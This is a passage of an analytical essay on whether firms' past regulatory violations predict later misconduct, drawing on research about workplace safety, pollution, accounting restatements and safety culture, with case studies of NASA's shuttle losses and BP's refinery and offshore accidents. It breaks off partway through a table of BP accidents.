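Regression to the mean could account for part of the drop. OSHA was more likely to return to workplaces where the first inspection had found many violations, and some of those had been unlucky on the first visit. Their results would have improved on the second visit and levelled off afterwards, as they did in the data. However, some of the same researchers also found that the number of violations rises with the time since the last inspection, which luck alone would not explain. This suggests that factories improve after a visit and then slip back.

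A factory that halves its violations can still have more than other factories. If one factory goes from twelve violations to six and another from four to two, the first still has three times as many.

### Fixing the clause and missing the rest

Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, come closest to measuring what an extra violation adds to a forecast. They studied 2,965 listed US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014, of which 694 had at least one OSHA violation in that time. For each company in each year, they used the total number of earlier violations to predict violations per 10,000 employees in the following year. They controlled for the company's size, industry, profitability and number of inspections, among other things.

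Each additional past violation was associated with 7% fewer violations of the same clause, 3% more violations of other clauses, and 2% more violations overall. Fan and colleagues think that many companies correct the fault an inspector cites without looking for similar ones. For example, a company required to write a procedure for storing a hazardous material may do so without training the workers who handle the material.

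In absolute terms, the 3% rise in other violations was about twelve times as large as the 7% fall in repeat violations, because repeat violations were much rarer. They averaged 0.034 a year per 10,000 employees, compared with 1.1 for other violations. The study also relied on OSHA's repeat label, which normally excluded breaches more than three years apart. Companies may therefore have repeated old violations more often than the study measured.

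Repeat violations also fell most right after a violation. A violation in the previous year was associated with about 14% fewer repeats, and the effect was weaker for violations from two to five years earlier. Managers' memory of the clause they broke seems to fade over time.

It's less clear that violations caused the increase in other breaches. The main model compares different companies in the same industry and year, not just each company with its own past. Companies with long records may always have been more dangerous places to work, which would produce the same increase. Fan and colleagues ran another test to reduce the influence of unmeasured traits, such as managers' appetite for risk, and found an increase of similar size. That makes the causal explanation more plausible, but the test assumes that certain past figures are unrelated to those traits.

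The overall increase didn't hold for companies certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard that requires regular outside audits of safety management. Among them, past violations were associated with slightly fewer later ones. Companies choose whether to seek certification, so the standard may attract firms that would have learned from their mistakes anyway.

### Which polluters offend again

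In *Pinpointing persistent polluters*, Hunter (2023) studied the 2,952 English companies with a pollution record to find what distinguishes those that reoffend. Most had only one recorded violation. Utilities, large companies and new companies were more likely than others to reoffend, while a fine for the first offence made no measurable difference.

All these companies had at least one offence, so a regulator who looked only at whether a company had a record would have treated them alike. Knowing their size, sector and age would have improved the forecast. The result for utilities probably reflects exposure, at least partly, since a water company runs many treatment works and discharges from them every day. Size may matter for the same reason. In the American water pollution study, companies with more facilities had more violations in total but fewer per facility.

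The result for new companies is harder to explain by exposure, because they have usually had less time to offend. In the study of 4,621 US firms, Kluin and colleagues report, older firms had more years with violations in a simple comparison, but younger firms were riskier after the researchers controlled for other differences. New companies often lack settled procedures and experienced compliance staff. However, two US studies of financial misconduct found no effect of age after controlling for company complexity, so the pattern may not extend beyond pollution.

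Regulators often use past violations to help decide which companies to inspect. In *Testing the assumptions of history-dependent approaches to regulation*, Hunter (2025) compared 445 companies that had one environmental violation between 2010 and 2021 with 1,826 that had several and 4,500 that had none. Companies with higher short-term debts, fewer assets and lower net income were more likely to have committed violations, whether one or several. Utilities were more likely to be repeat violators.

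Financial trouble therefore appears to be a warning sign that regulators could use before a company has any record of violations. *Exploring the Relationship Between Profit-Squeeze and Occupational Safety and Health Violations* (Schell, 2005) describes it as a common explanation for why some firms offend more than others. Hunter also found that violators tended to have a higher return on equity, the profit a company makes on its shareholders' money, which fits this explanation less well. However, heavy borrowing can inflate that figure, so a high return doesn't necessarily mean the business is healthy.

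Repeat violators were a small minority in the first British sample but outnumbered one-time violators by four to one in the second. The two periods overlap, and English companies are unlikely to have changed that much in a few years. The difference more likely comes from how each study selected companies and counted violations, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how often a typical polluter will reoffend.

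### What a record adds to size, industry and inspections

A company's size strongly predicts how many violations it will have. In Fan and colleagues' data, a company whose workforce was one standard deviation above average had about 1.3 more violations a year than a company of average size. Someone who knows how many people a manufacturer employs can therefore make a reasonable guess at its violation count without seeing its record.

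After controlling for size, industry and inspections, each additional past violation raises the predicted violation rate by only 2%. For a company with 10,000 employees, that is one extra violation every 38 years. Ten more past violations would mean one extra violation about every four years, a rate about 23% above the average. That difference is enough to help a regulator choose between two otherwise similar factories.

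These figures probably understate the value of a full record. The model controlled separately for how many years each company had gone without a violation and how many of its past violations were wilful or repeated, both of which an outsider would learn from the record. It also controlled for the number of inspections, although a bad record is one reason inspectors visit, and it counted violations from every earlier year equally. When Fan and colleagues used only the previous year's violations, each one was associated with a rate of other violations about 42% above the average. Much of the difference from the earlier figures is arithmetic, because one violation in a single year suggests a much higher rate of offending than one more in a total accumulated over decades.

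The known traits also leave much unexplained. Mendeloff and colleagues accounted for a factory's size, industry and union presence, the type of inspection, the rule and the earlier penalties, but their model predicted repeat citations only slightly better than assuming the same risk in every case. Some of the unexplained variation is luck, and some is probably lasting differences in how well managers run their plants, which outsiders can seldom observe directly. A long or recent run of violations, measured against companies with similar exposure, is one of the few public signs of those differences, though a single old violation is a very weak sign.

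## Does misconduct in one area predict misconduct in another?

Regulators often have to judge a company on its record in a different field. A securities regulator may know only that the company's factories broke pollution rules, and a government assessing a software firm's new AI system may know only how the firm treated buyers of its earlier products. Such a record is useful if some companies tend to break rules of all kinds. Violations caused by a local failing, such as one badly run plant, would not predict misconduct in a new market.

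Kluin and colleagues explain that a company that keeps breaking one kind of rule needs a different remedy from one that breaks many kinds. In the first case, the cause is probably specific to that rule, and the company may simply lack the expertise to comply. In the second, the cause is more likely to be the company's culture or structure. Criminologists have found that most individual offenders commit various types of crime.

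Few researchers have checked whether companies that commit one type of offence also tend to commit others. Most of the 33 long-term studies that Kluin and colleagues reviewed covered one or two types of offence, and most of the others added all types together. Only Baucus and Near, in their study of Fortune 500 companies, analysed the types separately. They found that much the same conditions preceded most types of offence, with a few exceptions for antitrust. This is weak evidence that the same companies commit different types of offence. If large companies are more prone both to fix prices and to sell unsafe products, size will predict both offences even when different companies commit them.

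Fan and colleagues found a small spillover between related rules. Each past workplace safety violation was associated with 3% more violations of other safety clauses. The same agency enforces these rules, and the same factory manager is often responsible for following them. A harder test is whether a company's record in one field predicts its conduct in another with different staff, rules and investigators.

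### From factories to company accounts

*Profiling* (Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal, 2017) tested whether trouble over products, competition, workers and pollution predicted false financial accounts at listed US companies.

The researchers matched federal records from 1994 to 2011 to 12,578 companies and found at least one entry for 4,621 of them. The product records were recalls and warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration. The competition records were cases brought by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, including some over deceptive business practices. The labour records covered injuries, safety breaches, discrimination and unpaid wages. The environmental measure was the weight of toxic chemicals that a company's sites released, divided by its sales.

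In each of the four categories, the researchers ranked companies every year from 1 to 10 against others in the same industry and gave zero to those with no entries. They added each company's four ranks for a yearly total of up to 40, then averaged the totals over five years so that a lasting pattern would count for more than one bad year.

The index is a loose measure of lawbreaking. A factory can release toxic chemicals legally, companies start some recalls themselves, and injury rates, which are part of the labour score, don't reliably indicate the risk of a major accident. The data also have gaps, probably because the researchers failed to match some records to the right companies. The companies listed as clean include Archer Daniels Midland, which pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 1996, and the chemical makers Dow and DuPont, whose plants must report toxic releases every year. Random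 gaps like these usually weaken an association, so the true link may be stronger than the measured one.

Kedia and colleagues then compared up to 57,920 annual observations from 1998 to 2011, including those of companies with no entries. They controlled for size, age, profitability, debt, growth, type of auditor and other factors. Companies with a worse index were more likely to misreport in the following year on all four of the study's measures. These were restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published; restatements showing overstated income; SEC action over false accounts; and class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many investors.

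The researchers calculated what would happen if a company's index rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of the typical difference between companies. Because they used a logarithmic scale, this meant a rise from about 0.5 to about 2.2 out of 40. That is a fairly minor increase, since a single year in the worst tenth of an industry, in one category, adds 2 points to the five-year average. The table applies their results to 10,000 companies that are average in every other way.

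| Outcome in a given year | Average record | Record one standard deviation worse | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company later corrects that year's accounts | 1,200 | 1,310 | 9.2% |
| Correction shows it had overstated its income | 80 | 90 | 12.5% |
| SEC takes action over that year's accounts | 44 | 55 | 25% |
| Investors bring a class action over that year | 90 | 100 | 11.1% |

The introduction to *Profiling* gives the 12.5% figure for restatements in general, but the calculation covers only restatements that corrected overstated income.

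The percentages are relative increases, and most of the base rates are very low. The 25% rise in SEC actions means 11 more companies in every 10,000. An investor who avoided every company with the worse record would exclude about 9,945 that faced no such action for every 55 that did.

Very bad records predict a larger increase in risk. The 20 largest companies in the worst group had an average index of about 20. If the model still holds at that level, about 97 in 10,000 companies with such a record would face SEC action over a given year's accounts, compared with 39 in 10,000 with an index of zero. That is two and a half times the risk, but about 99% of the companies with the worse record would still face no SEC action over that year's accounts. By the same calculation, about 16% of them would have a restatement of any kind, compared with 11% of companies with an index of zero.

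Pfizer was among those 20 companies. In 2009 it settled a case over illegal drug marketing, its fourth such settlement in ten years, and in 2012 it faced allegations of bribing foreign officials. It also faced allegations of financial misreporting at some point in the period. But Kedia and colleagues chose Pfizer as an example because it had trouble in several areas, and a company of its size has many chances to offend in each.

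The association weakened in a stricter comparison, which paired companies that had a record with similar companies in the same industry and year that had none. A record still predicted restatements in general and SEC action, but it no longer clearly predicted class actions or restatements that lowered income. Companies were also more likely to misreport if others in their industry had bad records, regardless of their own record.

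### Penalties and later restatements

A later study of 6,297 US companies replaced the index with actual penalties recorded in Violation Tracker from 2000 to 2019. It excluded SEC penalties, since an SEC penalty and a restatement can arise from the same false accounts. In a year when a company paid a penalty for a non-financial violation, it was 1.5 percentage points more likely to issue a restatement than similar companies, compared with an average restatement rate of about 9% a year. It was also 7.5 points more likely to issue one in some later year of the study, compared with an average of 22%.

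Unlike the index, this study distinguishes between some types of offence. A workplace safety penalty was associated with a 5-point higher chance of a later restatement, and an environmental penalty with an 8-point higher chance. Environmental penalties did not predict restatements in the same year. Larger penalties were associated with more restatements in later years, but not in the same year.

These results depend heavily on how the study chose its comparison companies, which it matched on industry, profitability, debt, age, auditor and share performance. Before matching, the data imply a gap of only about 2 points in later restatements, so most of the 7.5-point gap appears only after matching. The list of controls also leaves out company size, although bigger companies have more sites for inspectors to penalise. The study counts a restatement 15 years after a penalty as a successful prediction,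 which makes the 7.5-point figure hard to use in a forecast for next year.

Altamuro and colleagues (2022) found a similar link within the drug industry, where American companies that failed Food and Drug Administration inspections were more likely to restate their accounts. Factory operators who neglect sterilisation rules have little to do with the accounts department, so the overlap suggests a company-wide cause.

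### Does the tendency belong to the company or its people?

If Jeremy Lever was right that only executives have propensities, a company's record should stop predicting much once the managers responsible have left.

Kedia and colleagues studied 298 chief executives who had worked at more than one company. They modeled each executive as having a personal level of risk that stayed the same from job to job, then tested whether the company's record also predicted misreporting. Differences between executives helped explain misreporting in six of the eight versions of the model, and the company's record still predicted it in six of the eight.

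The executives may have brought bad habits with them, or companies with bad habits may have hired executives who already had them. The part of the risk that stayed with the company could also come from people, since the managers directly below the chief executive often remain when a new one takes over.

Simpson and Koper (1997), in *The changing of the guard*, studied antitrust offending by 43 manufacturers over 22 years and found that it generally fell after a change in top management. Companies led by people with a background in finance or administration offended more than others. It made no difference whether the new leader came from inside or outside the company, which doesn't fit well with the idea that insiders absorb a bad culture and pass it on.

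Some of the fall may have been regression to the mean, if boards tend to replace chief executives after an unusually bad run. The study covered only antitrust, so it can't show whether new leaders make a company more law-abiding in general.

Data on people who change employers are much better for financial advisers, because a public US register lists both their jobs and their offences. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) followed about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It defined misconduct as criminal convictions, penalties from regulators or civil courts, dismissals after allegations, and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or award. About 7% of advisers had at least one such record.

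In an average year, 0.6% of advisers committed misconduct. Those with a record of misconduct were 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit it than colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year, so their risk was about five times the average. The firm's culture can't explain the gap, because these colleagues shared an employer. Advisers with a record may have had different clients or sold riskier products, but the gap suggests that much of the tendency toward misconduct comes from the individual.

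The share of advisers with another entry fell slowly, from 11% in the first year after an offence to about 4% in the fifth and 1.5% in the ninth. Some of the early entries may come from a single dispute that dragged on, but that is unlikely to explain entries in the ninth year.

Misconduct rates also differed between firms. At the brokerage Oppenheimer & Co., almost one adviser in five had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. If the share of a firm's advisers who offended was one percentage point higher in one year, it tended to be a third of a point higher in the next. Misconduct was also nearly 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a misconduct record.

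Hiring and firing help explain why these differences persist. Nearly half of advisers who committed misconduct left their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of those who left after misconduct, 44% found another job in the industry within a year, usually at a firm that employed more people with misconduct records. Firms with more misconduct were less likely to part with an adviser who offended and more likely to hire offenders from other firms.

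A firm can therefore keep its character as its staff change, because it goes on choosing the same kind of people. Lever's distinction between companies and executives then matters less, since dismissing a few offenders, or even the chief executive, would change little if the firm kept its recruitment and disciplinary habits.

Most of these offences concerned the way advisers treated their customers, so the study shows how misconduct persists within one line of work. Repeat offenders may also specialise. Egan and colleagues found that they were 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to commit a particular type of offence if they had committed it before.

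### Why trouble in different areas might go together

Kedia and colleagues attribute much of the link between violations and false accounts to culture. In their view, a company that cares more about finishing a job than about how its employees do it will have both unsafe plants and unreliable accounts. But they inferred a bad culture from the violations themselves and had no separate measure of it, so their results also fit any other cause that affects a whole company.

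Pressure for results could lead to misconduct in several areas at once. A plant manager who must meet a profit target can put off repairs, and head office can meet its own target by manipulating the accounts. Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at companies suspected of adjusting their reported profits. Raghunandan (2021) found that companies were more likely to underpay workers illegally when they had reasons to inflate profits. Kedia and colleagues tried to account for pressure by controlling for how much the chief executive gained when the share price rose, and a bad record still predicted misreporting. But that control doesn't cover the targets set for more junior managers and staff. If pressure is the main cause, a company's current finances and bonus schemes may predict its next offence better than violations from five years ago.

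Weak controls could also allow misconduct in several areas at once, because the same internal auditors, training and complaint lines often serve the whole company. When Kedia and colleagues accounted for whether companies had reported serious weaknesses in their internal controls, a bad record still predicted class actions, while the reported weaknesses did not. Their measure covered only disclosed weaknesses in controls over financial reporting. In Taiwan, Chang and colleagues (2021) found no link between restatements and weak controls over operations.

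For a forecaster, extra scrutiny is the most troubling explanation, because it could inflate a company's record across several fields, just as return inspections can within one. After a scandal, auditors may check more carefully and lawyers may look for investors to represent. A few SEC enforcement officials told Kedia and colleagues anonymously that the agency relied mainly on whistleblowers' tips to find false accounts and did not use a database of federal violations. This makes it less likely that the SEC singled out companies for their records, but news of a scandal may also prompt whistleblowers to come forward.

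The same misconduct can also be counted in two areas. If a company recalls a dangerous product and its share price falls, investors may sue it for hiding the danger, and the recall will seem to have predicted the lawsuit. Restatements are less likely to be double-counted in this way because they require an error in the accounts. The modest link that both large studies found between violations and restatements is therefore better evidence than the lawsuits are that trouble in one area makes trouble in another more likely.

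## How long does a weak safety or risk culture last?

Kedia and colleagues had no direct measure of culture. Researchers in industrial safety measure it, mostly by questioning workers, and have also studied whether organisations change after a disaster, and for how long. An old accident is still useful to a forecaster if dangerous habits survive for decades, but much less so if they disappear within a few years.

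### Measuring a safety culture

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats danger in practice. Most studies measure it with surveys. Workers rate their agreement with statements such as "managers give safety a high priority", and researchers average the answers for a team or site. They usually call the result safety climate, because it records what employees think at the time.

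Auditors inspect equipment and paperwork and interview staff, but they can pass a site where nobody follows the written procedures. Companies also count incidents, including near misses (when something goes wrong but does no harm). The count can fall because a site has become safer or because workers have stopped reporting incidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear being punished or losing a bonus.

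Beus and colleagues pooled earlier studies to see how well surveys predict injuries. Across 11 samples covering 448 work groups or sites, those with better scores tended to have fewer injuries later. The correlation was −0.24, which means the scores accounted for roughly 6% of the differences in injuries between groups. The results varied so much that the true relationship could be zero in some workplaces.

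Survey scores correlated slightly more strongly with past injuries (−0.29) than with later ones. Workers who have seen colleagues get hurt tend to rate their employer lower. A poor score therefore partly reflects past accidents, and it adds less information for someone who already has the accident record. Questions about managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries better than most, with a correlation of −0.30 and fairly consistent results.

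A newer review, *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018), gives even less reason for confidence in safety climate surveys. It combined 120 samples with about 81,000 people, using individual workers' answers instead of group averages. Better scores correlated at 0.49 with safe behaviour but only −0.14 with accidents and injuries. The figure for behaviour probably overstates the link, since workers often report on their own conduct. The correlation with accidents was also about 0.13 closer to zero when the survey came before the accidents instead of after them, which would remove most of its value for forecasting.

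Safety climate survey results go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment* (Bergman, Payne and colleagues, 2014) compared a survey at a multinational chemical manufacturer with incidents before and after it. The data covered 42 sites in a dozen countries over four years, according to Safety+Health's *Safety assessments should be conducted at least every 3 months, study says*. The survey predicted incidents best within a month and less well in the second and third months. From four months on, it had "basically no predictive power", Bergman said.

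A plant's culture is unlikely to change completely every four months. Managers may have acted on the bad results, or the answers may have reflected temporary conditions such as a backlog of repairs. Either way, an old survey is a poor basis for a forecast, and outsiders rarely see recent ones.

Most of this research concerns injuries to individual workers. Researchers have tested surveys much less often against process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and releases from industrial plant. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, compared 12 survey statements, some of them from a survey of BP's American refineries, with process safety incidents at 62 sites of one manufacturer. Sites where workers reported good routine housekeeping had fewer small fires over the next year (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer of the more serious environmental releases (−0.42). Sites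 that corrected safety problems promptly also had fewer of both. Responses to two statements that sound more relevant, about operators' power to shut down equipment and managers' attention to process safety in audits, did not predict incidents.

The researchers calculated 144 correlations between the 12 statements and 12 categories of later incident. Only five were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance. The two housekeeping results are strong enough that they are probably real, but most of the survey did not help predict later incidents. The most serious incidents, those causing more than $150,000 of damage, were too rare to analyse.

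### How NASA got used to warning signs

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, explains how a dangerous practice can become routine without anyone deciding to be reckless. It examines NASA in the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not expected to damage them. In 1981 engineers found damage after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it, concluded there was enough margin for safety, and accepted the risk. Each later flight that returned safely with damaged rings seemed to confirm the decision.

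The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. They could not prove it, and their managers withdrew the objection. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules. NASA had formally accepted the risk, so an outsider looking for violations would have found few.

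NASA redesigned the joint and strengthened its safety staff. In February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that foam had come loose on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures, although the design did not allow for it. Four months before the accident, foam had dented a booster on the shuttle Atlantis, and NASA had kept flying. The board concluded that habits from the Challenger era had returned, including pressure to keep to the schedule and too little concern about unexpected damage. Vaughan helped the board compare the two accidents, so its findings are not independent support for her theory.

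NASA fixed the shuttle's O-rings after the Challenger accident, but then treated foam strikes the same way it had treated the O-ring problem. Fan and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in factories that began complying with the clause an inspector had cited but kept breaking others. But the shuttle flew safely 87 times between the two accidents. Someone who predicted in 1988 that NASA's habits would destroy another shuttle would have waited 15 years to be proved right.

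### Learning and forgetting after accidents

Other research on space launches is more encouraging. Madsen and Desai's *Failing to learn?* (2010) studied organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004, and found that they learned more from failures than from successes and that the lessons of failure faded more slowly. According to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), organisations that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. If that were true of all organisations, a company's past disaster would be a reason for some optimism.

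Rocket launches, however, are unusually good for learning. A rocket either reaches orbit or does not, so engineers soon find out whether a repair worked. Oil refinery managers may wait decades for a comparable test. Failed launches are also hard to hide, whereas a near miss at a refinery may never become known outside the control room.

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, proposed that companies alternate between learning from serious errors and forgetting what they learned. A serious error shifts a company's attention to safety from other aims, such as efficiency or new products, but the company later drifts back. They tested this on 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, companies ran larger clinical trials and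 published more about the results after a serious error with a drug. Then the press and the public lost interest, and managers turned to launching products and cutting costs. Success at preventing another error also made managers feel safe enough to relax.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) applies the idea to organisations as different as NASA and BP. The data cover only drug companies over eight years, and larger trials suggest effort but don't prove that fewer patients came to harm. Still, the cycle would explain why a forecast based on the latest accident can be wrong. A company may be most careful just after a disaster, when its record looks worst, and become less careful as years pass without another.

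### Banks in two crises

Two financial crises nearly a decade apart struck the same banks, making it possible to test whether a weak risk culture lasts. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world sold risky assets. A much larger crisis began in 2007. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2011), in *This Time Is the Same*, compared how 347 US banks fared in each. The banks that suffered most in 1998 should have done better the second time if they had learned from the experience, or suffered again if they had kept the same way of doing business.

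Some bankers believed they had learned. In March 2008, six months before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, its chief executive said, "We learned a ton in '98." He had also run the bank in 1998.

Banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again from July 2007 to December 2008. For each additional percentage point of share value that a bank lost in 1998, it lost about two thirds of a point more a year in the later period. Controlling for size, borrowing and other traits weakened this link, but a bank whose 1998 result was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse than average still lost about 6 points more a year, when the average bank was losing 31%.

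The 1998 result also helped to predict which banks would fail. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 (7.5%) had failed. A result one standard deviation worse in 1998 raised the chance of failure by about 5 percentage points, to roughly one in eight. That is a large increase for a result from nine years earlier, though most such banks would still have survived.

The pattern came mainly from the fifth of banks with the heaviest losses in 1998. It held for the larger half of the banks in the sample but not for the smaller half. It was about the same whether or not a bank had kept its chief executive, so replacing the chief executive did not seem to end the pattern. The banks that did badly in both crises tended to have grown quickly, borrowed heavily and relied on short-term loans, all of which outsiders could have seen in their accounts.

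Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2012), describing the published version of the study, attributes the pattern to a lasting risk culture, to the banks' business models, or to both. The researchers did not measure culture, and a business model that makes money in good years may be enough to explain the result. Shareholders may have accepted the risk of a crash in return for higher profits. The sample also excludes banks that had collapsed or sold themselves by 2006. The study shows that exposure to danger can last nine years inside a company, but losing money in a crisis is not a violation of the law.

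### BP from Grangemouth to Texas City

Official investigators have reported on accidents at the British oil company BP since the early 2000s, so readers can check what outsiders could have known before each one.

Within two weeks in May and June 2000, BP's refinery and chemical complex at Grangemouth, in Scotland, had a power failure, a burst steam main and a large fire. Nobody died. A court fined BP £1 million. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 2003. It found that BP had high standards on paper but did not meet them consistently at the plant, and that managers had failed to act early enough as performance got worse. It advised companies to track warning signs of major accidents, because injury figures did not provide them.

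An outsider who read that report could reasonably have expected trouble at other hazardous BP sites with the same weaknesses, but nothing in it pointed to a particular refinery in Texas. One investigation also could not show whether BP was worse than other oil companies, because they might have done no better under the same scrutiny.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that was open to the air, forming a cloud of vapour that exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near temporary offices, and injured 180 others.

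In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, blamed years of cost-cutting, worn equipment and a failure to learn from earlier releases at the same unit. BP had inherited many of these problems when it acquired the refinery in its merger with the American company Amoco at the end of 1998, but it had then run the plant for six years and cut its budget.

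The warnings were much clearer inside the company. Two months before the explosion, consultants who had surveyed the refinery's workers told its managers that many workers feared dying on the job. The survey was a good forecast, and it fell within the three months for which Bergman and colleagues found such surveys useful. Outsiders did not have the survey, but they knew that three workers had died in accidents at the site in 2004. That was enough to rank Texas City among the more dangerous American refineries, but not to predict an explosion in any given year.

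### Why low injury rates were misleading

Texas City's injury rate had been low and improving before the explosion, and the Chemical Safety Board found that managers had relied on it as a sign that the refinery was safe. BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. In January 2007 the panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for good process safety across these refineries.

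Injuries and explosions have different causes. Gloves, handrails and careful driving prevent many injuries, but they don't stop a tower from overflowing. That takes working instruments, sound pipes and enough trained operators, and a company can neglect all of these for years while its injury rate falls.

Injuries and major accidents also differ in how often they happen. Suppose a refinery averages 20 recorded injuries a year and one major explosion every 50 years. Managers will soon notice if injuries double. But if poor maintenance doubles the risk of an explosion to one every 25 years, the chance of getting through the next ten years without an explosion falls from 82% to 66%, so most refineries with the doubled risk would still not have had one a decade later.

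The same mistake recurred offshore. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on the evening of 20 April 2010. Managers from BP and its contractor Transocean were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work for a day.

### BP after Texas City

A year after the Texas City explosion, a corroded BP pipeline at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil. BP had not sent an inspection device through the pipe since 1998. Workers had complained for years about weak corrosion control, so outsiders who followed the oilfield had some warning. The Texas explosion gave less warning, because it happened in another business with different managers and equipment. In 2007 BP companies agreed to plead guilty to environmental crimes over both accidents.

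The Baker panel surveyed workers at five BP refineries and found that each had its own process safety culture, with significant weaknesses at all of them. The panel praised openness and trust at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and was fairly positive about Carson, in California. It found a lack of trust between managers and workers at Texas City, at Whiting in Indiana and at Toledo in Ohio, with signs of improvement at Texas City and Whiting. The panel also warned that such weaknesses were unlikely to be limited to BP.

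Someone who had read the report could have made a much more precise forecast than someone who knew only that BP ran the sites. Toledo was a worse risk than Cherry Point, and Texas City was still dangerous but perhaps improving.

Safety at Texas City improved more slowly than BP had promised. After the explosion, BP agreed with OSHA to correct a list of hazards. In October 2009 OSHA proposed a record penalty of $87.4 million, citing 270 failures to correct those hazards and 439 new wilful violations. BP disputed the findings and said it had spent more than $1 billion on the refinery. In 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million over the uncorrected hazards, and it later settled most of the remaining citations for $13 million.

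The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, reported in May 2010 that two BP refineries, Texas City and Toledo, accounted for 97% of the most flagrant violations OSHA had found in the refining industry over three years. Inspectors had scrutinized BP especially closely after 2005, and they could count a single type of fault many times. But extra attention alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between BP and other companies, particularly since inspectors were visiting their refineries too in the same period.

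By the spring of 2010, therefore, an outsider had good reason to expect more violations at those two refineries. The next disaster happened at sea, when oil and gas burst through a well that the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling for BP, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. A commission appointed by President Obama reported in January 2011 that BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton had all made serious mistakes, and traced most of them to poor management. For example, workers had misread a crucial pressure test, and the companies had no reliable system for checking such decisions.

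Tony Hayward had taken over as BP's chief executive in 2007 and promised to make safe operations his priority. Simpson and Koper's study found that new leaders tended to reduce antitrust offending, but three years under Hayward did not prevent the blowout. BP's record justified rating the company as riskier than its rivals, but was little help in predicting which of the company's many operations would fail. Someone who had watched only injury rates would have picked the Deepwater Horizon as one of the safest.

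### The Toledo fire

Two workers died at the Toledo refinery in September 2022. OSHA had already proposed penalties there of about $2.4 million in 2006 and $3 million in 2010. The second time, inspectors found that BP had done what an earlier settlement required but had left hazards in parts of the plant the settlement did not cover.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) describes how a leak on the morning of 20 September forced operators to shut down part of the refinery, which upset other units. That evening an operator opened a valve that sent naphtha, a flammable liquid, into a tower that was then handling only vapour. The tower overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas. A control room operator told workers to drain the drum as fast as they could. Two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, opened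 it and released the naphtha onto the ground. Its vapour caught fire and killed them both. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2024) said when it announced its findings that the brothers may have thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical used to clean gas.

Operators had received 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire. One of the most frequent in the last 75 minutes was for the flow into the drum, but investigators found no sign that anyone in the control room had acted on it. The refinery had judged its alarm system by monthly figures, which met the industry's targets in most months of 2022. Like the injury rates at Texas City, these figures were reassuring but did not measure the danger, because a monthly average can meet its target even if operators cannot keep up with the alarms on the day of an accident.

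Naphtha had already flowed into the same drum by the same route in 2019, when the refinery lost its steam supply in cold weather. Workers drained it safely that time. BP investigated using the Five Whys, a method of repeatedly asking why each event happened until a root cause is found. The investigators recommended changes to a piece of equipment that had frozen and become blocked, but no lasting measure to stop naphtha from overflowing into the drum. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP could have put better safeguards in place if it had acted on that warning.

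The Board also found similarities to Texas City, where a tower overflowed in 2005 and led to an explosion. In 2007, the Baker panel urged BP to use the lessons of that explosion to become a leader in process safety. Fifteen years later, a BP refinery still relied on operators to notice and stop an overflow.

Before the fire, outsiders could have known about the Baker panel's concerns and the OSHA penalties, but probably not about the 2019 incident. A 2007 forecast that Toledo would have a fatal process accident before Cherry Point would have looked sensible and eventually proved right. But it would have been much less useful for judging whether Toledo was safe in 2012 or 2017.

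### One culture or several?

BP's accidents happened in different businesses, at sites it had acquired in different ways. It has since sold all four onshore sites.

| Accident | Deaths | How BP came to run the operation | BP's exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grangemouth, 2000 | 0 | BP's own refinery since the 1920s | Sold in 2005 |
| Texas City, 2005 | 15 | Merger with Amoco in 1998 | Sold in 2013 |
| Prudhoe Bay, 2006 | 0 | Through Sohio, an American company it fully took over in 1987 | Sold in 2020 |
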